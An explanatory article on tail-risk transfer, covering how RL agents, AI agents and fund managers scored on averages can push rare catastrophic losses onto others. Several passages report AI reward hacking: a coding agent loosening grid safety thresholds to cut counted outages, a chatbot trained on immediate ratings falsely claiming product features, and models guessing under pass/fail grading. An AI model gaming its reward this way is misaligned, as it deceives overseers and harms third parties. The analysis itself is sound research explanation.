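# How agents scored on average performance pass rare catastrophic losses to others

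## What does it mean to pass tail risk to someone else?

Tail risk is the risk of outcomes that are very unlikely and very bad. The name comes from probability graphs, where common outcomes form a hump and rare ones form thin tails on either side. Tail-risk transfer happens when a person, firm or computer program improves its own results by adopting a method that works slightly better nearly every time but, on rare occasions, causes a disaster that harms someone else. The best-known cases come from finance. The same pattern can arise with AI agents, which are programs that pursue a task over many steps by running commands, editing files or placing orders. Developers mostly judge these agents by how often they succeed, and the agents work on systems that other people depend on.

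### Averages and tails

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and reward. In the standard picture, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out at length, an agent interacts with an environment. At each step the agent observes something, acts, and receives a reward, a number that rates the action in that situation. The rule by which it chooses actions is its policy. One complete run of a task is an episode, and the total reward over an episode is the return. (Formulas often shrink later rewards by a discount factor. At 0.99 per step, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.86. A task with a single mark at the end can do without this.)

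The same policy can produce a different return each time, because the environment varies and the policy may involve chance. So the usual aim is to maximise the expected return, which is the sum of all possible returns, each weighted by its probability. An agent with this aim is risk-neutral, meaning that it ranks policies only by their average return, however widely the returns spread around it.

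Equal averages can hide very different worst cases. Here are two policies, with returns in arbitrary points:

| | Usual return | Rare return | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 9 or 11, equally often | none | 10 | 9 |
| Policy B | 11, in 99 episodes of 100 | −89, in 1 episode of 100 | 10 | −89 |

Policy B's average is 0.99 × 11 − 0.01 × 89 = 10, so a risk-neutral agent has no reason to prefer either policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) makes the same observation about actions with equal expected returns and very different risk profiles when discussing methods that learn the whole distribution of returns. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average over a chosen worst share of outcomes, would also distinguish the two policies.

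Anyone who watched both for a while would probably pick B, since B beats its own true average in 99 episodes out of 100. *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* (Taleb and Sandis, 2013) points out that the true average of a distribution with a long tail of losses tends to be hard to see for this reason. In one of the paper's heavy-tailed examples, more than 90% of the results are better than the true average.

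A risk-neutral agent that runs thousands of episodes, keeps every gain and bears every loss can reasonably treat A and B as equals, provided a loss of 89 is not ruinous. But suppose another person bears the 89-point loss and B's record shows a 0 for that episode. B's recorded average rises to 10.89, so B now looks like the better policy, although its effects on the world have not changed.

### What the score leaves out

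It helps to have names for the two sets of books. The *recorded score* is what the evaluation or reward function counts for the agent. The *outside loss* is harm from the agent's action that falls on others and is missing from the recorded score. The *full result* takes in both:

full result = recorded score − outside loss

Economists make a similar distinction between private cost and social cost, which correspond roughly to the recorded score and the full result. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) describes an externality as an effect on people who take no direct part in a transaction. For example, the owner of a polluting factory weighs the direct costs of production but ignores the neighbours' health bills and the lost tourism. The factory's private cost is therefore lower than its cost to society, and it produces too much.

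The match is imperfect, though. A polluter's private costs are money the polluter pays, while a recorded score is a measurement that somebody designed. The designer can easily leave out a loss that their own company will suffer, so "outside" here means outside the score, even though the loss may fall within the company.

The subtraction also needs both quantities in the same unit, and common evaluations don't supply one. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) observes that the dominant practice is to report the average rate of task success, which doesn't distinguish a harmless formatting error from the deletion of files. The paper's own safety measure improves on this by grading each task in which the agent breaks a rule at 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0, depending on the severity of the violation. The paper leaves the resulting safety score out of its overall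 reliability average, because averaging would obscure an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the other 1%. Still, the grades only sort harms into levels. A high-severity violation counts four times as much as a low-severity one, however much harm it did to the person affected. Calculating the full result requires an exchange rate between harm and completed work, which can be stipulated in an invented example but would often be a guess in real cases.

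### The shared-server example

Suppose several teams store their files on one server that keeps filling up, and an agent is assigned to clear old files. Each clean-up is one task, and the evaluation records 1 for success and 0 for failure.

The agent could use either of two methods. The careful method might trace the owner of every folder before deleting anything and give up where it finds none, so some clean-ups free too little space. It succeeds on 90% of tasks and harms nobody. The fast method chooses files by their age and location. On 1 task in 10,000, it deletes another team's data. That task scores 0, and the other team loses the value of 2,000 successful tasks. The fast method succeeds on 95% of all other tasks.

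| | Careful method | Fast method |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that delete another team's data | none | 1 in 10,000 |
| Success rate on all other tasks | 90% | 95% |
| Recorded score when a deletion happens | does not arise | 0 |
| Outside loss when a deletion happens | does not arise | 2,000 |

In the terms above, each task is an episode, the 0 or 1 is its return, and the two methods are two policies. To keep the example simple, one task's outcome has no effect on the next, and an ordinary failure has no consequence beyond the missed point.

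A deletion gets a recorded score of zero, the same as a clean-up that runs out of time. The score therefore counts the disaster as one missed success, and the other 2,000 points of damage appear only in the full result.

### Who may bear the loss

In the example, the loss falls on another team. In other cases it might fall on the operator, the person or organisation that runs the agent, who could lose backups or a reputation, or on the user who asked for the work, if the clean-up also deletes a live project. It might fall on a downstream component, which is any program, agent or person that receives and depends on another component's output. For example, a reporting program that reads the deleted files every night would now produce incomplete reports. Or it might fall on a third party, someone who neither operates the agent nor asked for its work. The other team on the server is a third party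 in this sense, even if it works down the corridor from the operator.

Insurers sort these losses by who can make a claim. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for an insurance market for AI agents, separates damage to the policyholder's own systems, data, operations or reputation from harm to a business partner, customer or member of the public who then sues. The division also matters for tail-risk transfer because an operator who suffers a loss can change the scoring, while a third party usually has no access to it and may not know it exists.

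Downstream components make the count harder, because a small error can grow as it passes through them. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, warn that errors which are acceptable in isolation could compound in networks of agents. If the reporting program feeds a purchasing system, the damage from one deleted folder extends beyond the folder's owner.

An agent's routine action, such as ordering supplies, can affect many third parties. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces the effects of one such order, which changes the vendor's book, a rival's revenue, the manufacturer's cash and, if the product is safety-critical, the risk that workers bear. None of these parties took part in the decision to let the agent order. The work treats expected harm as the product of the probability of failure, the exposure, the agent's authority to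 act and the propagation of the error, summed over every party the action affects. An agent differs most from a clerk in how its errors propagate. A clerk who misreads a page places one bad order, while an agent keeps placing them until somebody corrects the page or stops the agent.

That list of affected parties is perhaps too broad here, because it includes rivals who lose sales. Few people would count a sale lost to ordinary competition as harm. A worker's injury is plainly harm and belongs in the outside loss.

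### Transfer without intent

An agent can pass tail risk to someone else without intending to. During training on the shared server, the agent tries both methods over many tasks, and after each task the learning algorithm makes the actions that led to a high score a little more probable. If the fast method scores higher on average, the agent comes to use it more often. The score doesn't include the other team's loss, so that loss does nothing to make the fast method less probable.

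Selection can have the same effect without any learning. An organisation that tests several finished agents on the same tasks and deploys the one with the highest average may not learn of the risk of a deletion until one happens. Hammond and colleagues list selection pressures of this general kind, from both training and deployers' choices, among the main risk factors in multi-agent systems. Whether a given score favours the fast method depends on the success rates and on how heavily the score penalises a disaster.

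*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a larger-scale example. A coding agent maintains the software that runs an energy grid, and its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages on this grid are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces the number of outages but raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout. This can happen even if the agent has no wish to cause a blackout, because its reward counts small outages and the tests miss the large one. The utility would bear part of the loss, and its customers would bear much of the rest.

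People can also pass tail risk to others without meaning to. According to Taleb and Sandis, someone who keeps the gains, escapes the losses and is judged only on past performance does best by hiding risk in the tail. They propose that risk-takers share in the damage, and they apply this remedy to "voluntary and involuntary" risk hiding. They have in mind both crooks and people who have mistaken a run of good luck for skill.

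Not every catastrophic loss can be explained as an accident. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* agrees that training for average-case performance can fail to control the probability of rare, harmful events. Its central case is an engineering assistant that might one day suggest building a doomsday device, and it argues that a system could not do something so complex at random, so some deliberate process would have to lead to it. That seems right for doomsday devices but is much less convincing for deleting a folder, which takes one short command and a wrong belief about who owns the files. The shared-server example is a simple accident of this kind, and the claim that no intent is necessary is strongest for such accidents.

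### Agreed and imposed transfers

"Risk transfer" also has an older, legitimate meaning. *Risk transfer*, a glossary entry from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), defines it as an arrangement in which one party shifts the financial consequences of a risk to another and gives that party benefits in exchange. With insurance, for example, a household pays premiums and the insurer pays out after a flood. The entry also covers families and neighbours who help each other after a disaster on the understanding that the help will be returned. The international standard for risk vocabulary, reproduced in the IADC Lexicon's *Risk sharing*, classes risk transfer as a form of risk sharing, the "agreed distribution of risk with other parties".

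A party asked to take on a risk can refuse, ask questions or set conditions. An insurer who knows about a riskier method can also charge more for it, so whoever chose the method pays for the added risk. The shared server has neither safeguard. The other team had no chance to refuse, receives nothing for the 9,999 tasks in 10,000 that leave its data intact, and may not know that an agent can reach its folders. CORE Econ's *Air pollution*, part of an economics textbook, traces external effects to this kind of gap, where property rights and contracts are absent or don't cover the harm. Its example is second-hand smoke, where the person breathing it cannot sue the smoker.

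Imposing a risk on someone else can be acceptable. Driving to work puts pedestrians at some risk, and a rule against all such risks would forbid nearly everything people do. The server case is troubling because the other team bears the risk of a severe loss for a small gain in somebody else's score.

Suppose the operator did pay the other team a monthly sum for bearing the risk of deletion, and the team accepted knowing the odds. Having agreed, the team would have much less to complain about. But unless someone subtracted the payment from the agent's recorded score, training would favour the fast method exactly as much as before.

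Insurance can fall between the two kinds of transfer. According to Trout and colleagues, most of the risk from AI agents currently lies in "silent coverage", meaning existing cyber and liability policies that neither expressly include nor exclude it. The insurer signed a contract and collects a premium, but set the premium without this risk in mind. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. Some insurers have begun to exclude the risk, which returns it to the businesses.

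Even a properly priced insurance policy can leave the insurer with risk it wasn't paid to take, if the policyholder's conduct changes after signing. Helbling describes moral hazard, in which people act for their own benefit and leave others with the damage, as a form of externality. The usual example is a policyholder whose conduct the insurer cannot check. If the server's operator bought cover for deletions while the agent used the careful method, then switched to the fast one without telling the insurer, the insurer would be carrying a risk it had not agreed to or been paid to bear.

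## When does a higher average score reward a rare catastrophe?

It does so when a change of method raises the average recorded score, but raises the average outside loss by more. Write S for the recorded score on one task, L for the outside loss, and E[ ] for an average weighted by probability. Training maximises E[S]. The average full result is E[S − L], which always equals E[S] − E[L]. If Δ stands for the change when an agent moves from one method to another, training favours the move whenever ΔE[S] is above zero, and the move does more harm than good whenever ΔE[S] is below ΔE[L]. Tail-risk transfer pays when both are true:

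0 < ΔE[S] < ΔE[L]

On the shared server, the careful method averages 0.90 and harms nobody. The fast method succeeds on 95% of the tasks without a deletion, so its recorded average is 0.9999 × 0.95, or about 0.950. Once in 10,000 tasks, it causes a deletion that loses another team 2,000 points, an average loss of 0.2 points per task.

| | Recorded average | Average outside loss | Full average |
|---|---|---|---|
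| Careful method | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Fast method | 0.950 | 0.200 | 0.750 |

Switching to the fast method gains about 0.05 and loses 0.20, so the condition holds comfortably. It would stop holding if each deletion lost less than about 499 points, or if deletions happened less than about once in 40,000 tasks. At one deletion in 100,000 tasks, the fast method's full average would be 0.930. By this measure it would be the better choice, and its higher score would be justified despite the small risk of disaster.

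The trouble starts when the loss drops out of the score. That can happen in five ways, and each needs a different repair.

### The reward does not cover the person harmed

The shared-server example has this gap. Suppose the deleted folder belongs instead to the operator, who subtracts 2,000 points from the score when it disappears, while the agent and the odds stay the same. The fast method's recorded average falls to 0.750, and training now favours the careful method.

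Firms can have a financial reason to leave such losses out, according to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026). Checking an agent's work takes scarce human time. If the check costs more than the firm is prepared to spend, the firm may use the work unchecked, betting that its share of the losses from any failure will be less than the cost of the check. The wider economy bears the rest of the risk. In their model, the volume of bad output is the amount of agent labour multiplied by the share that nobody verifies and by how far the agents have drifted from what people intended. The model explains the motive, but its formula has no term for how rare or severe a failure is, so it cannot show whether a particular switch meets the condition above.

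Even a firm that wants to penalize an agent for the harm may struggle to trace what caused it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that one harmful order can have several joint causes, including a vendor's web page, the search system that retrieved it, the model that acted on it and the permission that let the agent buy. Without a record that links decisions to actions, nobody can divide the blame among them.

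### The score has a floor

Suppose the operator does assign −2,000 to a deletion, but the training software raises every reward below −1 to −1. The fast method's recorded average is then 0.9498, compared with 0.9499 with no penalty.

Engineers call this reward clipping, and they use it because very large numbers can destabilise learning. It was common in agents that learned to play Atari video games in the 2010s. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) describes its effect in *Ms. Pac-Man*, where eating a ghost earns at least 100 points and eating a pellet earns 25. An agent with clipped rewards had no more reason to pursue ghosts than pellets. When the rewards were rescaled instead, the agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) adds that clipping makes some games, such as *Bowling* and *Skiing*, impossible to solve. Overall results still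 tended to be good, because in many Atari games an agent can do well by collecting many rewards, whatever their size. Clipping at the lower end similarly makes a very large loss count the same as a much smaller one.

Language-model training uses similar limits. *LongR* (2026), a method for training models to reason over long documents, has a reward with a maximum of 1 and no minimum. Cutting the reward off at −1 raised the model's score on a long-document test from 36.23 to 36.98. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compresses its rewards to between −1 and 1 so that outliers don't make training unstable. With a larger reward model (the model that rates the answers), training was stable without these adjustments, and results were about as good or slightly better.

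The extreme values in these two cases are probably quirks of an automatic rating, so the floor may hide nothing important. A floor becomes dangerous if engineers also use one for agents whose worst scores represent real damage. There is still a good argument for bounding rewards. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) found that a lower ceiling reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward to score well without doing better work. But that experiment varied the upper limit, and a designer could cap gains without limiting losses, at some risk to stability.

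Pass/fail grading sets a cruder floor on the score for a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) observe in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most benchmarks give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a model that guesses whenever it is unsure will outscore an otherwise similar model that admits its uncertainty. *ConfClip* (2025) makes the same objection to 0/1 rewards in training, and replaces the 0 for a wrong answer with a penalty that grows with the model's confidence.

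*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) works out how large a penalty has to be. Suppose a wrong answer loses k points, a right one earns 1 and declining to answer scores 0. An answer with probability p of being right then scores p − k(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than k/(k + 1). With a penalty of 4, answering raises the average score only when the agent is more than 80% confident. With no penalty, as in pass/fail grading, even a guess that is unlikely to be right raises it. If the server clean-up involved only one folder, the 2,000-point loss would mean that the agent should delete it only if more than 99.95% sure that nobody needs it.

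Models do respond to changes of this kind. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave full marks for admitting uncertainty as well as for correct answers, with a separate penalty for moving too far from the original model. The original model rarely declined a question, but after training it declined 55.2% of the questions in one test and 27.5% in another, while its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. However, wrong answers are common, so the model had far more examples to learn from than it would for a deletion that happens once in 10,000 tasks.

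### The agent can go bankrupt

Running out of money can also limit an agent's losses, as limited liability does for shareholders. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that adds every gain and loss to a budget. If a loss is larger than the budget, the budget drops to zero and the process stops. An agent with b points left can therefore lose at most b, however bad the outcome. Its only objective is to maximise expected total reward over a fixed number of rounds.

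Their main example is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's patience. A satisfied user is worth 10 points, a neutral one 1, a dissatisfied one −20 and a very dissatisfied one −100. The last column of the table applies when the assistant has 10 points and one round left.

| Assistant's choice | User's reaction | True average | Average for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | neutral | 1 | 1 |
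| Moderate answer | 90% satisfied, 10% dissatisfied | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | 95% satisfied, 5% very dissatisfied | 4.5 | 9 |

The agent loses only its last 10 points if either answer gets a bad reaction, so it picks the very detailed answer, which fails half as often as the moderate one but does five times the damage when it fails.

An agent that goes bankrupt also loses everything it could have earned later, so it has more to lose when more rounds remain. The paper proves that an agent with a small budget takes risks when the end is near, and can favour survival over a higher payoff when many rounds remain. With a large enough budget, it chooses according to the true averages. In the assistant example, the agent gives up the risky answer somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds.

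An agent's bankruptcy transfers tail risk when someone else has to cover the losses the agent could not. The paper's example is a financial agent that stops collecting rewards when the company fails, while the human it acts for remains liable for the debts. A harsher penalty doesn't help, because an assistant with 10 points would lose only 10 whether its worst outcome were −100 or −1,000. The paper proposes raising the reward for a safe alternative, and proves that this can work if the safe action and the dangerous one have no possible outcomes in common. But in the one-round case above, the reward for a neutral reaction would have to rise from 1 to more than 9, and the assistant would then ask for more detail even though a moderate answer has a much higher true average.

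The same thing can happen on the server. Suppose a deletion nominally costs 2,000 points, but the operator retires an agent when its budget reaches zero. With a budget of 10 and one task left, the fast method averages 0.949 for the agent, still well above the careful method's 0.90. The agent would have enough to lose to prefer the careful method only if more than about 500 tasks remained.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also tested five language models on a gambling game. Each model started with $1 and in each round could take a silver coin that always paid $1 or a gold coin that won or lost $10 with equal chance. The game stopped if the money ran out. Over three rounds, choosing gold first gives a higher expected final total than choosing silver first ($6.88 against $6.50), because a player with $1 can lose only that dollar. The three reasoning models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet)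 chose gold when told to take their time and silver when told to answer quickly. The other two models chose silver. Over ten rounds, all five chose silver.

The researchers offer this as an illustration, without statistical claims, and these models are now old. The prompt didn't mention anyone who would have to cover the missing $9, so the stopping rule the models worked out doesn't show that they would knowingly leave a debt with another person. The theory assumes a single resource, known probabilities and a perfectly rational planner, so it doesn't show whether an agent that learns by trial and error would find the same loophole.

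### The damage appears after scoring

Suppose the other team opens its folder only at the end of the quarter. Months earlier, the evaluation recorded a score of 1 because the deletion freed enough space. Nobody goes back to change it, so the disaster now counts as a success. The fast method's recorded average rises from 0.9499 to 0.9500, and the outside loss still averages 0.2 per task.

Language models are often trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which raters compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) observes that raters usually judge answers at the time of the conversation, before anyone has acted on the advice.

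In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers about products whose features only the chatbot could see. One version learned from ratings given right after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after the rater had seen a simulated outcome of the purchase. A language model gave the ratings during training, and 200 people then tried the trained chatbots.

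People rated the chatbot trained on immediate ratings 3.74 out of 5 at first, but 2.65 once they learned whether the product met their needs. Users regretted 64% of their decisions with this chatbot, compared with 23% with the version trained with hindsight. On a scale where an unsuitable purchase scores −1 and the cheapest suitable one scores 1, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings averaged −0.16 and the hindsight version averaged 0.43. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings falsely claimed that two products had the 8K resolution the customer wanted.

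This is good evidence that early scoring can reward harmful behaviour. But the harm was common and fell on the user. Simulated hindsight would probably protect the shared server less well, because simulating an ordinary clean-up would nearly always produce an ordinary result.

### The disaster never occurs in training

An operator could count the other team's loss in full, set no floor and wait until the end of the quarter, and still train an agent to use the fast method. Suppose the agent tries that method on 5,000 tasks. There is about a 61% chance that none of them leads to a deletion, in which case the method averages about 0.95 in the training data. If exactly one deletion occurs, the average loss in the data is 2,000 points over 5,000 tasks, or 0.4 per task, which is twice the true figure.

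Long training doesn't rule out rare failures. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) spent 300,000 episodes training a simulated humanoid to stand. The trained agent still fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so an evaluation with tens of thousands of random trials could easily have missed these falls.

### Is averaging to blame?

An average lets thousands of small gains make up for one disaster, but a correct average also includes the disaster, at its full size multiplied by its probability. Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company for which one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. Any car that has such accidents more often than once in 100 million miles has a negative average return. A company that knew the accident rate and maximised the average would keep that car off the road.

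On the server, an agent that maximised the full average would also choose the careful method, by 0.90 to 0.75. In all five versions of the problem, the loss shrinks or disappears before anyone calculates the average. The bankruptcy model is perhaps the clearest case. Its agent is risk-neutral by design, and it takes bad gambles because the budget caps its losses.

So averaging is not the cause of tail-risk transfer. Someone who accepts this can still have reasons to give rare losses special attention.

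One case is ruin, where a single loss ends all future earnings. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but carries a 1% risk that someone in a crowd destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe route 80, but a robot that always takes the direct route will almost certainly be destroyed eventually. The example is a weaker case against averages than it looks, because the error comes from averaging over a single trip. If the expected rewards are added up over the robot's working life, the safe route is ahead by the 23rd trip.

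Their coin game is a harder case. An agent starts with 100 points and stakes everything on each toss, gaining 50% on heads and losing 40% on tails. Average wealth grows by 5% per toss. But after two tosses, the four equally likely results are 225, 90, 90 and 36, so three in four agents have lost points even though the average is about 110. After many tosses, nearly every agent is close to zero, and a few enormous fortunes account for most of the average. Agents trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, also ended with less than they started with. The average is correct, but it is a poor guide for anyone who can play only once. Losses on the server add up rather than compound, though a deletion that put the other team out of business would be more like the coin game.

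Another reason is that estimates of rare losses are often poor. An operator who believed that deletions happened once in 50,000 tasks, when they actually happened once in 10,000, would calculate a full average of 0.910 for the fast method and choose it. The problem is worse when losses have no clear limit. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) restates a result about heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme values are unusually likely. For any such distribution, there is another that is almost identical by a standard measure but has an average as large as one likes. For example, moving one millionth of the probability onto an outcome worth a billion points raises the average by about 1,000, and an observer would probably notice nothing. The result concerns inflated rewards, but reversing the sign gives the same problem for losses.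 The server avoids the extreme version because its loss stops at 2,000, but a limit is harder to name for an agent with access to a payment system.

The last reason is that a full average adds up points without regard to who gains or loses them. Even at one deletion in 100,000 tasks, where the fast method scores higher on average, the other team bears all the risk. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) examines whether an agent should copy its user's attitude to risk or whether developers should set or restrict it, but in the server example neither option gives the other team a say.

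The answer can also depend on how many decisions one considers together. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) uses the term "moral proxy problem" for the question of whom an agent stands in for. A user who thinks about one clean-up sees a 1-in-10,000 chance of a deletion. A developer whose agents perform a million clean-ups should expect about 100 deletions. Thoma argues in LSE's *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021) that these two ways of framing a decision can lead to different choices wherever there is risk, even when one choice has no effect on the next. People's attitudes to small and large gambles also tend to be inconsistent. This inconsistency is irrational under expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, but the theory doesn't identify which attitude should change. In an abstract for the Global Priorities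 Institute, Thoma concludes that this leaves regulators with a dilemma over whether agents that impose risks should be risk-averse at all. The developer's average is a good forecast of the results of a million clean-ups with the fast method, about 50,000 extra successes and 100 deletions, but it doesn't settle whether the teams that lose their data should have to accept that exchange.

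## How do fund managers build good records on hidden tail risk?

Fund managers build these records mostly by selling insurance against rare events. The monthly premiums look like returns from skill, but when the event happens, the investors bear the loss. The incentive is easier to see in a firm that has borrowed money.

### Gambling with borrowed money

Suppose a firm owes its lenders 100 and must choose between two projects, and the one it chooses will be its only asset. The safe project pays 110. The risky one pays 115 with probability 0.95 and otherwise nothing.

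| Average payoff | Total | To the owners | To the lenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe project | 110 | 10 | 100 |
| Risky project | 109.25 | 14.25 | 95 |

The risky project is worth 0.75 less in total, but the owners expect to make 4.25 more from it. If it fails, limited liability means they don't have to repay the debt, so the lenders lose 100 while the owners lose only the 10 they could have had from the safe project. The owners prefer the risky project only when the firm owes more than 15.

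Economists call this risk-shifting, and Jensen and Meckling (1976) gave the classic account of it in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*. They point out that limited liability moves the basic risk of a business to someone else rather than removing it. In their example, which is more reckless than the firm above, an owner who has put in $10,000 and borrowed $100 million will want projects with an enormous payoff, even if they have very little chance of success. They compare this to playing poker with borrowed money. The gamble taken by the firm in the table is less conspicuous because it pays a little extra 19 times in 20, so a lender who looked at only a few of the firm's past projects would probably be impressed.

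Ignoring interest, lenders who expect the gamble would pay only 95 for the firm's promise of 100. The owners would then have 95 now and an expected 14.25 later, or 109.25 in all, when they could have had 110 by committing to the safe project. The owners therefore bear the 0.75 that the gamble loses on average, which gives them a reason to accept restrictions. Jensen and Meckling explain loan covenants (conditions that limit what a borrower may do) and audited accounts in this way. They doubt that covenants can rule out every harmful gamble, because conditions detailed enough to do so would almost require the lenders to run the firm.

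This correction only works if somebody names a price before the gamble, which never happens on the shared server.

### A fund that sells crash insurance

A hedge fund is a private investment fund that faces few trading restrictions and discloses little about its trades. Its manager commonly charges "two and twenty", which means 2% of the fund each year plus 20% of any profit above a benchmark. The manager usually pays nothing back after a loss.

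One way to earn such fees is to sell put options. A put option gives its holder the right to sell something at a fixed price by a set date. If a stock index stands at 1,000, a put at 930 is worth exercising only if the index falls by more than 7%. Traders call this option 7% "out of the money". The buyer pays a premium for protection against a crash, and the seller keeps the premium whatever happens. In most months the index doesn't fall that far, and the whole premium is profit.

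Lo (2001), in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, simulated a fund called Capital Decimation Partners that did little but sell puts on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The puts were about 7% out of the money and expired within three months. The simulation used actual market prices from January 1992 to December 1999.

| 1992–1999 | Simulated fund | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
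| Losing months, out of 96 | 6 | 36 |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Sharpe ratio (return for the risk taken) | 1.94 | 0.98 |

According to the economics blog Econbrowser, $100 million invested in the fund would have grown to $2.7 billion, compared with $367 million in the index, and the fund would have made money in every calendar year. Its one serious setback came in August and September 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and the fund lost nearly a third of its value. The next two months were among its best, and it finished the year up 87.3%.

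An investor who saw a list of the fund's positions would notice the options. Lo's second imaginary fund avoids this by trading only shares and cash. It buys more of a company's shares as the price falls and sells them as the price rises, in amounts that reproduce the payoff of a put that the fund has sold. For one company whose shares started at $40, the trades amounted to selling a put on 10 million shares with a strike price of $25. In a position report, this looks like ordinary bargain hunting, and an investor who saw every holding in a portfolio of 500 such companies could still miss the risk.

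Selling this kind of insurance openly is legitimate. Lo points out that reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, sell it as their business. They know what a catastrophe could cost them and set aside capital to pay for it, whereas the investors in Capital Decimation Partners would have thought they were paying for the manager's skill.

### Why the Sharpe ratio rewards it

The Sharpe ratio is the most common way to compare funds that take different amounts of risk. It divides a fund's average return above the safe interest rate by the standard deviation of its returns, a measure of how much they vary.

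Suppose a crash comes in 2% of months, and a contract that pays $1 in a crash sells for 4 cents. Someone who sells one contract each month makes 2 cents a month on average with a standard deviation of 14 cents, so the true Sharpe ratio is about 0.14 per month. But there is a 62% chance of no crash in two years. In that case the seller earns exactly 4 cents every month, so the measured standard deviation is zero and the measured Sharpe ratio is infinite.

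Short records aren't the only problem. Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002), in *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, worked out which portfolio has the highest true Sharpe ratio for a manager who cannot forecast anything. Its return above the safe rate in any state of the world i is

x̄ + γ(1 − qᵢ/pᵢ)

where x̄ is the average excess return, pᵢ is the true probability of the state, qᵢ is the probability implied by the price of insuring against it, and γ is a positive constant. People pay extra to insure against crashes, so q/p is high there and the portfolio takes its heaviest losses in a crash. In the example above, q/p is 2 in a crash and about 0.98 otherwise. With ordinary options, the best approach is to sell puts and also to sell calls, which means giving up the largest gains in exchange for more premiums.

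Giving up large gains raises the Sharpe ratio because the standard deviation counts an unexpectedly good year as risk. Goetzmann and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical fund that has an analyst in every industry who always knows which of its firms will beat the others. Between 1981 and 1999, the fund would have made money every year, often a great deal, but its Sharpe ratio would have been only 4.26. Buy-and-hold share strategies often show ratios between 1 and 3 on paper, so perfect foresight within each industry looks only moderately better than a decent strategy.

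According to press reports, Integral Investment Management, a hedge fund in Dallas, boasted of the highest Sharpe ratio in the industry in 1998. The ratio apparently came partly from selling out-of-the-money puts. The fund promised steady monthly profits unless the stocks underlying the options fell by more than 30%. The Art Institute of Chicago invested and lost nearly $43 million.

A better performance measure can reduce this problem. *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* (Ingersoll and Welch, 2007) describes one that managers cannot game under certain conditions. It resembles an average of an investor's satisfaction with each return, with heavy losses counting more than gains of the same size. Nobody has found an equally good fix for managers' pay.

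### Copying a skilled manager's record

In *The Hedge Fund Game*, Foster and Young (2007) asked how good a record a manager with no skill could build by hiding tail risk. They use excess returns, which are what a fund earns beyond a benchmark such as government bonds. If a manager beats the benchmark by 10% in year t, the growth factor xₜ is 1.10. A manager is unskilled if they have no strategy with an average growth factor above 1.

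Their theorem is that an unskilled manager can produce any series of factors x₁, x₂, …, x_T, none of them below 1, with probability at least

1 / (x₁ × x₂ × … × x_T)

The proof shows how a manager can build such a record. Suppose the manager of a $100 million fund wants to report an excess return of 10%, ignoring ordinary interest. The manager sells 110 million contracts, each of which pays $1 if a stock index is below a certain level on a certain day. The level is chosen so that each contract is worth 1 − 1/1.10 dollars, or about 9.1 cents. The sales bring in $10 million, so the fund now holds $110 million, exactly enough to pay out on every contract. If the index is not below the level on that day, the fund keeps all the money and reports its 10%. If it is, the fund pays the full $110 million to the buyers and has nothing left.

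Stocks tend to grow faster than safe bonds because investors want some reward for the risk. The true probability of a fall, which would wipe out the fund, is therefore no higher than the 9.1% built into the contract's price. So the fund survives the year with a probability of at least 90.9%, or 1/1.10. If the manager repeats the strategy every year, multiplying the yearly probabilities gives the formula.

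The trade creates no value, because a 90.9% chance of having $110 million is worth $100 million on average, which is what the fund started with. It only concentrates all the losses in one rare event and spreads the proceeds over the other years. The manager doesn't need to know how a skilled rival makes money, and needs to trade on only one day a year, holding bonds the rest of the time. But the proof assumes that prices move smoothly, as in the standard model of option pricing, and that trading costs almost nothing.

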